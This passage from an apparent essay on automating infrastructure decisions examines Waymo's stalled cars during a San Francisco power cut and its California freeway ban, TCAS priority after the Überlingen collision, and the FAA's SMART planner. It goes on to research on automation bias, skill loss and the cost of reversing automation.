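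At first this worked. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But Waymo's product director told city supervisors, in a hearing that The Voice of San Francisco covered, that the power stayed off into the evening, the cars met more and more dark signals, and their requests overloaded the remote staff.

A backlog like this can grow quickly. Suppose 20 employees can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in all. At 35 requests a minute, cars rarely wait long. At 50, the queue grows by 10 every minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach the front. On a normal day the requests have unrelated causes, such as a badly parked lorry or a burst pipe, so they rarely come all at once. During the power cut, cars across the city sent the same question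 on the same evening.

The waiting cars then became an obstacle. Stanford CIS, a university centre for law and technology, noted that some blocked one another. It said staff might therefore have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the company treats each car separately. Officials later cited nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over.

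People had to collect more than 60 cars by hand. In KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, a fire department official says that firefighters can telephone Waymo to have a car moved, but that they can't always get through and the remote staff sometimes can't move it. One emergency employee spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, records that officials at the city's hearing described an ambulance delayed by 40 minutes and cars obstructing fire crews on their way to two fires. One of those fires, at the substation, had caused the power failure that stopped the traffic signals, and the dark signals had then stopped some of the cars.

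The remote employee was what Baum and Laux call a gate, because a car that asked for confirmation waited until somebody answered. On a city street, a waiting car can be as dangerous as a wrong turn. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when it had few cars. According to a Waymo filing, the company told the state that it couldn't always establish whether a stopped car had needed the help it was waiting for. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of driverless cars, called the episode an "operational management failure". That seems right, because the cars handled most dark junctions, but the company didn't have enough staff for the number of cars that might need help at once.

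Waymo's remedy was to send its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This reduces the number of questions to remote staff by leaving the decision to the software. It should prevent the same jam, but it also removes a check on any car that misjudges a dark junction. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argued instead that governments should regulate how such companies use remote staff.

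San Francisco could do little about either. Two state agencies control driverless taxis in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where and in what conditions the cars may drive, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry paying passengers. When the CPUC asked in January how many cars had stalled, Waymo's representative declined to answer, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo later provided figures. The city could hold hearings and complain. After another traffic breakdown on 4 July, its mayor wrote to the state asking for tighter rules, KQED reports.

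### California's freeway ban

The state's permits are specific. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) lists the types of road and the areas that the DMV has approved, most recently in November 2025. The CPUC approved Waymo's related application to carry paying passengers only in August 2026, almost nine months later (CPUC, 2026). Because the state grants permission in parts, it can also withdraw one part.

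Waymo began offering freeway trips to California passengers in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, several of its cars drove into active construction zones. The DMV imposed restrictions, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide, made corrections and gradually resumed the rides from late July. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

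California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Its spokesman pointed to the workers and equipment in freeway work zones (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in the rest of the country, having offered them in five of its 13 service areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). It still gives more than half a million rides a week on city streets, which were unaffected.

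Waymo says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and its general safety record is strong. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) gives the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo's cars were in 82 per cent fewer crashes that caused an injury, and 95 per cent fewer that caused a serious injury or death, than human drivers in similar conditions.

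The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, also found that Waymo had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, it counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the reduction varied by city, from 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles to 35 per cent in San Francisco.

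These figures are good evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on the roads where they have mostly driven. They are much weaker evidence about construction zones on freeways. Waymo's figures include only about six months in which California passengers could take freeway trips. A car that drives past workers without hitting anyone also adds nothing to the crash count, so a regulator who waited for the statistics to get worse would not act until somebody had been hurt. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, adds that Waymo keeps changing its software, so data from older miles may not apply to the current cars.

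The DMV acted six days after the Burlingame incident. It only had to see that the cars kept entering the closure and that its permit covered the road. It did not have to find out why, which could have taken months with trained models. The DMV also had more extreme options. Cruise, a rival company, had earlier lost its permits for driverless service and for testing without a human driver, according to a paper by the California Assembly Transportation Committee.

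Restoring the permission is harder to do well. The restriction lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem and that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo had already made corrections after May, but they failed. It is now testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect new evidence without sending driverless cars near road crews. There was no sign by early December that the DMV had lifted the ban.

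## Air traffic: a collision alarm pilots must obey and an AI planner that advises

California could take Waymo's cars off its freeways because the company needed a permit from a separate state agency. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both operates and regulates American air traffic control. It employs most of the country's controllers, runs their equipment and writes the safety rules.

Controllers keep individual aircraft apart, mostly by directing pilots over the radio. Other staff handle traffic flow management, planning how many aircraft use a stretch of airspace and when. Both jobs now use algorithms. When two airliners are about half a minute from a possible collision, a cockpit alarm gives the pilots instructions, which they must obey even if a controller tells them the opposite. The AI planner that the FAA introduced for traffic flow management in September 2026 only gives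 advice, which managers can decline.

### How two aircraft agree on opposite manoeuvres

The alarm is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS. It follows fixed rules and needs no equipment on the ground. In 1987 Congress required it on large airliners, a year after an airliner and a small private plane collided over Cerritos, near Los Angeles, killing 82 people.

About once a second, TCAS sends out a radio query. Nearby aircraft reply automatically with their altitude, and the delay before the reply shows how far away they are. Several distances in a row give the closing speed. The time left until the aircraft are closest is then roughly

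distance / closing speed.

Two airliners flying straight at each other at 450 knots each close at 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile per second. At normal cruising altitudes, TCAS alerts the pilots to the other aircraft about 48 seconds before they would meet, which at this speed is 12 nautical miles apart. At about 35 seconds, or 8.75 nautical miles, it tells them what to do.

Simple division can mislead when aircraft converge slowly. If they are 1.2 nautical miles apart and closing at 0.01 nautical miles per second, it gives 120 seconds, although a slight turn by either pilot could bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore calculates

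(r² − D²) / (r × s),

where r is the distance, s is the closing speed and D is a safety distance, 1.1 nautical miles at these altitudes. The slow pair now have 19 seconds, so the time test is met. For the head-on pair, the result changes by less than a second.

If the altitudes are also too close, or soon will be, TCAS compares a climb with a descent. It assumes the pilot takes 5 seconds to react and then climbs or descends at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. With 35 seconds left, the aircraft has 30 seconds to move and covers about 710 feet, which is 750 feet minus about 40 feet lost while it picks up vertical speed. TCAS normally chooses the direction that gives more separation, though it avoids making the aircraft cross each other's altitude if it can.

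When both aircraft have TCAS, the first to choose a direction transmits its choice, and the other must take the opposite one. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder identification number switches. In the head-on example, one aircraft climbs 710 feet and the other descends 710 feet, so they pass about 1,420 feet apart.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

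Late on 1 July 2002, two planes were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One was a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona with many schoolchildren on board, and the other was a Boeing cargo plane flying from Bergamo to Brussels. The Swiss company Skyguide controlled this airspace from Zurich.

One controller was working at two screens while his colleague rested, a night-time practice that Skyguide's managers tolerated. He was also guiding a delayed airliner towards Friedrichshafen on another frequency. Technicians were working on the radar system, so the visual warning of a conflict was unavailable. The main telephone lines were also out. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their screens and tried to call, but could not get through.

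| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:34:42 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 23:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 23:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 23:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 23:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports that it is descending because of TCAS |
| 23:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
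| 23:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended. The Tupolev's crew had already started to descend on the controller's instruction and continued. Its co-pilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, and the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller also told them that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

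The head-on example shows why this combination was so dangerous. Suppose both crews react within 5 seconds and move at the normal rate:

| Boeing | Tupolev | Vertical distance when they meet |
|---|---|---|
| Follows TCAS and descends | Follows TCAS and climbs | About 1,420 feet |
| Follows the controller and stays level | Follows the controller and descends | About 710 feet |
| Follows TCAS and descends | Follows the controller and descends | None |

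The aircraft would have stayed apart if both crews had followed the controller or both had followed TCAS. The controller did not know what instructions TCAS had issued to the pilots, because it sent him no message. The Boeing's crew reported its descent only 13 seconds before the collision, while he was busy with the delayed airliner. TCAS also had no information about his radio instructions.

Germany's accident investigators reported in 2004 that the controller had noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew had manoeuvred against the TCAS instruction. They also blamed the rules, which were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's flight manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional aid, which makes the captain's choice easier to understand. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees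 of negligent manslaughter.

A similar conflict had almost killed hundreds of people in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets narrowly missed each other. One captain had followed a controller's mistaken instruction instead of TCAS, and the sudden manoeuvre that followed injured about 100 people. Japan's investigators also asked for a clear order of priority between TCAS and controllers.

### Who gave the machine priority

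In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency through which governments agree on aviation rules, changed its procedures. Pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if it contradicts a controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and they must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the one TCAS gives. Once a pilot reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the traffic conflict is over.

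On the Sheridan scale, TCAS usually counts as level 4 because it recommends one action and a person flies it, though some newer Airbus aircraft can fly the manoeuvre on autopilot. The scale describes what the equipment does, so it doesn't capture the effect of the 2003 rule, which left the equipment unchanged but removed most of the pilot's right to reject its recommendation.

This took real control away from operators. A controller may have information that TCAS lacks, for instance about an aircraft whose transponder has failed, but for half a minute he can't use it to redirect a plane that is following a TCAS instruction. A pilot must follow the instruction even if he is sure he can see the other plane. The rule is sensible because at night he may be looking at the wrong lights, and the Tupolev's crew had been told to look on the wrong side.

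People nevertheless made the decision to give up this control. Congress had required the equipment, and governments later chose whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. TCAS was the better choice because it updates about once a second and coordinates both aircraft, while a controller speaks to one crew at a time and may be overloaded, as this one was. By choosing it, governments used public authority to give up most of the override, one of the four points of influence.

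Public authorities were slow to respond, however, and ICAO's change came almost three years after the near miss in Japan. Engineers also found a weakness in TCAS. The system can reverse its instructions if one crew does not follow them, but the version in use in 2002 did not do so when both aircraft were descending at nearly the same height, as they were at Überlingen. The European Union did not require a corrected version on existing airliners until December 2015.

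A country also has little freedom to change the rule on its own, because the rule works only if every crew in the same airspace obeys the same source. A parliament that restored the controller's priority would recreate the danger that led to the 2002 collision. The public therefore influences TCAS mostly through an international body whose delegates most voters don't know.

A successor, ACAS X, will make the logic behind the instructions harder to read. Its designers assign penalties to collisions, unnecessary alarms and changes of direction, and an optimiser calculates in advance the best instruction for each of a very large number of situations. The aircraft then looks up the instruction in a table. The table is too large for anyone to check line by line, but regulators can test it on millions of simulated encounters and ask the designers to change the penalties.

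### The 1981 strike

TCAS replaces a controller's judgement for a few seconds at a time. The rest of the work still depends on controllers, which seems to give them the kind of power that Boston's telephone operators had when they went on strike in 1919. The controllers' American union tested that power by striking in August 1981.

About 13,000 members of the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization walked out on 3 August over pay, hours and working conditions, although federal law forbade government employees to strike. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return and then dismissed more than 11,000. The FAA kept the system running with supervisors, controllers who had stayed and military staff. It also made airlines cut their schedules, at first by about half at the busiest airports in peak hours, so that the remaining staff could cope. Within weeks, airlines were flying roughly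 three-quarters of their normal schedule. The union lost its legal recognition in October, and the FAA needed years to rebuild its workforce.

The strikers lost even though no machine could have done their job. Being necessary to the system gave them less influence than one might expect because the government, unlike the telephone company in 1919, had enough substitutes, a prepared plan for reducing traffic and a law on its side.

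Controllers kept some influence. On 25 January 2019, during a government shutdown in which they had gone without pay for weeks, a handful of absences led the FAA to halt flights into LaGuardia Airport in New York. The shutdown ended that day. Other pressures to end it had been building, but the absences at control centres had quickly become a national political problem.

Traffic flow management affects how much controller absences disrupt flights. In 1981 the FAA cut flights to match its staff. Its new AI planner uses controller staffing as an input, so it could in principle help managers steer traffic away from a short-staffed centre. That would be useful whenever there are too few controllers, but it would also weaken the effect of a protest.

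### What SMART does

Suppose an airport can land 40 flights an hour and airlines have scheduled 40 arrivals between four and five in the afternoon, but forecasters expect a thunderstorm to halve the airport's capacity during that hour. The FAA's command centre can hold 20 of the flights at their departure airports. If it does and the storm misses the airport, those passengers are delayed unnecessarily. If it holds none and the storm arrives, 20 aircraft have to circle or divert. A more accurate forecast makes both mistakes less likely.

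The FAA hopes to get this from SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories). In June 2026 the agency gave Air Space Intelligence a 12-year, $875 million contract. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Picks ASI For Air Traffic Management Software*, explains that the contract also covers a replacement for the agency's main flow management system, to which SMART is an addition. The often-quoted $875 million therefore covers more than SMART.

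The FAA started using SMART on 21 September around Washington's three main airports. The system combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and staffing. According to *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026), it predicts congestion hours or days ahead so that staff can change schedules and routes before aircraft leave.

SMART is also supposed to improve how the FAA handles storms. ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026) cites a government fact sheet that says the agency closes airspace in large rectangles, although storms are irregular and often have gaps that aircraft could safely use. A more precise picture of each storm would let managers keep those gaps open.

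The FAA has not published enough to show how the planning software works. The term "predictive analytics" suggests trained models, perhaps with an optimiser that proposes the routes. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called the system essentially "dumb AI", and none of the public descriptions suggests an AI agent that acts on its own.

According to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026), specialists in Washington study SMART's output and send proposals to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre passes them to individual control facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

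In Baum and Laux's terms, these people are gates. But several gates in a row may provide less checking than their number suggests, as with the three reviewers at Optus. A local manager also receives a proposal that two other offices have already forwarded, so declining it means disagreeing with the command centre as well as the computer.

### What the reported savings can show

The FAA said that by 10 November SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. The total savings over 50 days were 30 hours and about 14,400 gallons. The rerouted flights averaged fewer than four a day, in an area whose three airports handle roughly 2,000 take-offs and landings daily. The savings are encouraging, but 180 flights is a small sample on which to base a national expansion.

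The figures also lack a comparison with what would have happened without SMART. Controllers and airlines were rerouting flights around storms long before it was introduced, so some of these 180 flights would probably have received a better route anyway. To measure what SMART added, the FAA could compare similar days with and without it, or have staff record their own plans before they see its proposal.

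An average for rerouted flights leaves out the effect on other flights. As with route apps, a shorter path for one aircraft can add to the queue in the airspace it enters. If 10 rerouted flights each save 10 minutes but 60 others each lose 2, total delay rises by 20 minutes, even though the rerouted flights save an average of 10. Nothing suggests that this happened, but no one could tell from the published numbers, which also don't measure safety.

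The agency's best example is a flight from Tampa to Dallas that it credits SMART with shortening by 42 minutes, according to ABC News. The direct route between those cities runs along or across the Gulf coast, far from Washington. Either the trial covered more than the announced area or this flight was not part of it, and which is true affects any estimate of how many flights SMART could have helped.

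Alaska Airlines, Delta, United and the US Air Force already use Air Space Intelligence's Flyways software, and the company says it has invested nearly $100 million in it. This is reasonable evidence that the technology works in daily operations. But an airline wants better routes for its own aircraft, while the FAA has to share limited airspace among competing airlines. The software's success with airlines therefore doesn't show that its objective suits the FAA's task.

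### The argument over the launch

FAA administrator Bryan Bedford argues that his staff knowingly manage thousands of scheduling conflicts every day, which end up delaying passengers. Dealing with these conflicts before departure should reduce delays and controllers' workload. Duffy has also promised lower travel prices and says a human will always manage American airspace.

The controllers' present union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, said at the launch that it had "not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation" of SMART (Daleo, 2026, *FAA’s Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union*). Its members can't legally strike, so consultation is one of the main ways they can influence a new system. They are also most likely to know when a route that looks clear on a forecast would cause trouble in practice. Other critics told National Public Radio that the project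 would not solve bigger problems with air traffic control (Rose, 2026, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*).

On 9 October more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to stop using SMART until it had answered their questions. They wrote that some front-line workers had learned of the launch only days beforehand or not at all (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). Citing the January 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport that killed 67 people, they also asked why the agency had chosen this region for the trial.

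A White House memorandum classes AI in traffic control systems as "high-impact", which requires testing before use, an independently reviewed impact assessment and adequate training. The lawmakers asked whether the Transportation Department had put SMART in this class. The FAA's argument that SMART doesn't control aircraft might support leaving it out. But the memorandum would offer little protection if an agency could avoid it by placing a person between the AI and the controls, especially if that person nearly always agrees with the AI.

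Don Beyer, a Virginia congressman who helped lead the letter, had called on launch day for an immediate suspension. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* that a conversation with Bedford then eased some of his worries, but he still wanted independently verified tests and feedback from controllers. On 13 October, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, to review the project. Johnsson (2026), in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool*, quotes their fear that SMART could "hallucinate safety-critical information". Hallucination is better known as a problem with language models, and it is unclear whether the danger applies here because the FAA has not explained what kind of models SMART uses.

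The FAA did not pause, and on 10 November it announced that SMART would cover the airspace of all 22 en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. The lawmakers had understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any national expansion, but the FAA announced the expansion 50 days after the launch. Its announcement did not address their questions about testing and training.

Three days later, a telecommunications failure stopped flights across the country for more than four hours. The FAA blamed ageing equipment and ruled out SMART as a cause, saying that it feeds no information directly into the air traffic control system. The lack of a direct feed plausibly explains why a fault in SMART would not disable a radar or a radio, but it doesn't prevent bad advice from reaching controllers through their managers.

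On 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote again to say they had still received no "substantive information" showing that the FAA had properly validated SMART before expanding it (Ryan 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*). They asked what would happen to air traffic control if SMART failed, and raised reports that the agency might have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace. The FAA declined to comment and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly (The Jerusalem Post, *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*). The lawmakers had asked for answers by 30 November, but no reply seems to have become public by early December.

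Congress could pass a law that bars the FAA from spending money on SMART or requires a completed evaluation, but a group of members can only make requests. The Government Accountability Office can investigate and recommend but can't order a pause. No outside body with powers like those of California's DMV had to approve SMART before the FAA turned it on. A separate office within the FAA oversees the safety of its air traffic service, but it answers to the same administrator who is promoting the project.

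### The number nobody has published

The lawmakers also asked how the FAA records whether staff accept or override SMART's recommendations. The agency does not appear to have published an acceptance rate, and the 180 rerouted flights are not enough to calculate one without the number of changes SMART proposed. The rate would be 90 per cent if SMART proposed 200 changes, but 10 per cent if it proposed 1,800.

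The rate at which local managers accept SMART's proposals would help show whether decisions are being handed over without an order. If managers accepted 60 per cent of proposals this winter and 98 per cent two years later, SMART would in effect be making most of the decisions, even though its formal role had not changed. The letter cites research on automation bias for this reason. The FAA has a shortage of controllers, and the letter notes that overworked people are especially likely to rely too much on a machine.

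A high acceptance rate could also mean that SMART's advice is good. To tell the difference, the FAA would need to record how long managers spend on each proposal, why they decline some, and what happens to flights after a refusal. It could also put deliberately poor proposals into training exercises and count how many managers accept. The Washington trial was a good opportunity to collect the first figures, because staff had recently planned without SMART.

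## What the cases have in common and where they differ

| Case | Who decides | Who can override | Who sets the objective and constraints | Who has public authority | Speed | Could people do it by hand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local telephone switching | Exchange equipment | Nobody, for a single call | Telephone companies | Telecoms regulators | Seconds | No |
| Long-distance call routing | Switches | Network staff, for groups of calls | Telephone companies | Telecoms regulators | Under a second | No |
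| Mobile network settings | Fixed rules, and AI agents at some companies | Engineers | Telephone companies | Telecoms regulators | Under a millisecond to minutes | Only slow settings, such as antenna tilt |
| Grid balancing and protection | Governors and relays | Nobody in time | Grid operators and plant owners | Regulators and standards bodies | Fractions of a second to seconds | No |
| Power station dispatch | An optimiser, with a dispatcher's approval at PJM | Control room staff | System operators, in their tariffs | FERC or the Texas commission | About five minutes | Briefly, at a higher cost |
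| Power market prices | Formulas and optimisers | Regulators, in an emergency | Market operators and regulators | Regulators and legislatures | Five minutes to a year | Yes, officials can fix a price |
| Traffic signals | Timed plans and optimisers | Traffic engineers and police | City engineers | City governments | Seconds | Yes, at a few junctions |
| Route apps | Drivers, who mostly follow the app | Drivers | App companies | Towns and states, through control of the roads | Seconds | Yes |
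| Driverless taxis | The car's software | Remote staff, sometimes | The company, within its permits | State agencies | Fractions of a second | Yes, with a driver in the car |
| TCAS | Fixed rules in the cockpit | Pilots, only if obeying would endanger the aircraft | Governments and standards bodies | Governments, through ICAO | About a second | The rules forbid it during an alarm |
| SMART | Local managers, on the software's advice | Local managers | The FAA and its supplier | Congress, by passing a law | Hours | Yes |

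Software makes the decision in most of these cases, but an identifiable company or public body still sets the objective in all of them. The need for speed only partly explains why people stopped doing some of the work by hand. Nobody could open a steam valve fast enough to replace a governor. But an operator could connect a local call in seconds, and telephone companies could have kept some switchboards if they had been willing to pay for them.

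### Speed and volume

Even when each decision is slow enough for a person to check, there can be too many to check. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), people checked emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly found in company reports. After the first few, each check took an average of 48 seconds, or 75 an hour. A SCOOT network of 50 junctions makes 6,000 split decisions an hour, so checking the splits alone at that pace would take 80 people.

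In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial control rooms, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem that hiring 80 people would not solve. She pointed out that companies install a computer because it can take more into account, more quickly, than a person can. So the person supervising it can't check its reasoning in real time, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

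Bainbridge's argument is strongest where a decision takes effect at once. Dispatch is a partial exception, because a separate program can check within minutes that a schedule respects every limit. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge thought engineers had to provide a reliable automatic response. If they couldn't, and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. Spain's grid had automatic responses in 2025, but some of them pushed the voltage higher.

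Somebody usually has to order a handover made for speed, which gives people a chance to object that they don't have when a handover happens through habit. People could object to TCAS, for example, when Congress voted to require it.

### When advice becomes the default

Automation bias can lead a person to miss a problem because the machine did not report it, as FirstEnergy's operator did in 2003, or to act on wrong advice from the machine. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found automation bias among experts as well as beginners. Training and instructions did not prevent it. People monitored automation least well when other tasks competed for their attention, which is normal in a short-staffed control centre.

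In experiments, AI advice has had large effects on people's judgement. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Experience helped, but even the very experienced fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

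Some training in AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. Those offered recommendations with planted errors in three cases scored 73.3 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for those offered error-free recommendations. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect of the errors.

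In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, 2,784 participants caught 82 per cent of wrong digits and about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong row or column of a table. They caught only 31 per cent of errors that broke the rules for which figures counted. This is worrying for infrastructure, where a serious mistake can look normal. The Optus firewall change was labelled "no impact", and a reviewer could spot the error only by working out what the change would do.

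The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the same experiment as evidence that people correct AI less when correcting takes extra effort. Participants did make fewer corrections when they had to supply the right figure, but they also made fewer unnecessary ones. Their accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 66 per cent when they only had to reject the wrong figure. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no clear difference. People who were sceptical of AI did better than enthusiasts, but the researchers measured these attitudes rather than assigning them, so something else about the sceptics may explain the result.

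People also reject good advice. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) overrode the AI in 30.5 per cent of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8 per cent of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7 per cent, so their overrides did more harm than good.

Suppose advice is right with probability p. A reviewer overrides a share c of the wrong advice and a share f of the right advice, and each override turns a wrong decision into a right one or the reverse. Review reduces the number of errors only if

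(1 − p)c > pf, which means c/f > p/(1 − p).

If the advice is right 90 per cent of the time, a reviewer is useful only if they are more than 9 times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice. At 99 per cent, they must be more than 99 times as likely. A more accurate system therefore needs a more discerning reviewer, even if nobody becomes complacent. The requirement is looser when missed errors do more harm than needless overrides. If they do 99 times as much, any reviewer who does better than chance is useful at 99 per cent.

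The experiments tested doctors and online workers rather than grid operators, and they included far more errors than a mature control system makes. Rarer errors would probably be harder to catch, because people would have less reason to look for them. Control room staff may do better because they know their equipment well. None of these experiments followed people for years, so they can't show how quickly a habit of accepting an algorithm's advice turns into letting it make the decisions.

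### Fading skills and harder tasks

People who rarely intervene also get worse at it. Bainbridge described how an experienced operator changes an industrial process smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct back and forth. After years of watching a machine, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. But the operator has to step in mainly when something has gone wrong, which is a harder job than the one they used to do every day.

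Operators who suddenly have to take over from an automated system must also act before they have a feel for what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get that feel. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual, evidently to keep their skills.

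Even highly motivated people can't watch a machine effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour, so alarms have to do it. Bainbridge asked who would notice when the alarms failed. She recommended "alarms on alarms" where necessary, but twenty years later FirstEnergy had none. She also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it, as rerouting did at Optus, and argued that automatic systems should fail obviously.

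Later research broadly supports her. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) discusses financial trading, where computers may make many more trades while someone is still diagnosing a fault. According to a lecture that NASA hosts online, more automation increases both the benefits when it works and the problems when it fails, but showing people what the automation is doing can reduce those problems.

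Some skills last longer than others without practice. In a 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Most could still fly well by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental work that computers usually did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Grid operators do mostly this kind of mental work.

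Evidence from medicine suggests that such losses of skill can appear quickly. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the change and 22.4 per cent in the first months after it. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop.

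Returning control to people from time to time can prevent complacency, according to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*. Airline pilots can practise on a quiet flight, but grid operators need a simulator because practising on the live grid could cause a blackout. Bainbridge's final irony was that operators of the most successful automation may need the most training, because they get the least experience from their ordinary work. A company that automates to save on staff has an obvious incentive to cut that training.

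### Why switching off gets more expensive

Feigenbaum and Gross did not study reversals, but their model of AT&T's slow automation also shows why a company would find it hard to bring people back. With the earlier figures, α = 0.2 and β = 0.15, an activity such as billing costs 0.65 when machines do both the switching and the activity's own task. If people took over the switching and nothing else changed, the company would lose the saving on switching and the benefit of matching the two tasks. The cost would rise by

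α/2 + β = 0.25, to 0.90.

A company with four such activities would pay an extra 1.0 in total, and one with twelve would pay an extra 3.0. Both have the same switching machines, but going back costs the second company three times as much because three times as many activities depend on the machines.

Power markets have built up this kind of dependence, because contracts, customers' bills and financial rights to power lines are all based on the prices the optimiser calculates. By the time a Texas court struck down the storm-price orders, companies had long since paid one another at those prices. One industry can also depend on another, as in San Francisco's power cut.

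A regulator's legal powers can stay the same while becoming harder to use. California could bar Waymo from its freeways while disrupting few people, because nearly all other freeway users still had human drivers. If driverless cars carried half the commuters in Los Angeles, the same order would strand them, and officials would hesitate longer before issuing it.

### Knowledge moves to suppliers

An organisation may also lose the ability to question a system because the people who understand it work elsewhere. Optus relied on Nokia to choose and review the procedure for its firewalls. Deutsche Telekom's agents use Google's models, and a private company supplies the FAA's planning software. SCOOT began in a British government laboratory, which the government privatised in 1996, and cities now buy the system from the laboratory's successor.

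Bainbridge observed that designers' errors can be a major source of operating problems, and a customer without its own experts is poorly equipped to find them. The evidence for this mechanism is thinner than for automation bias, since it consists mostly of individual cases, some of which are evidence against it. PJM's market monitor is an outside firm, yet it understands the auction well enough to dispute PJM's decisions in public. A buyer can also pay to keep knowledge, for instance by requiring access to records and employing people who can interpret them.

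### Human review as a remedy

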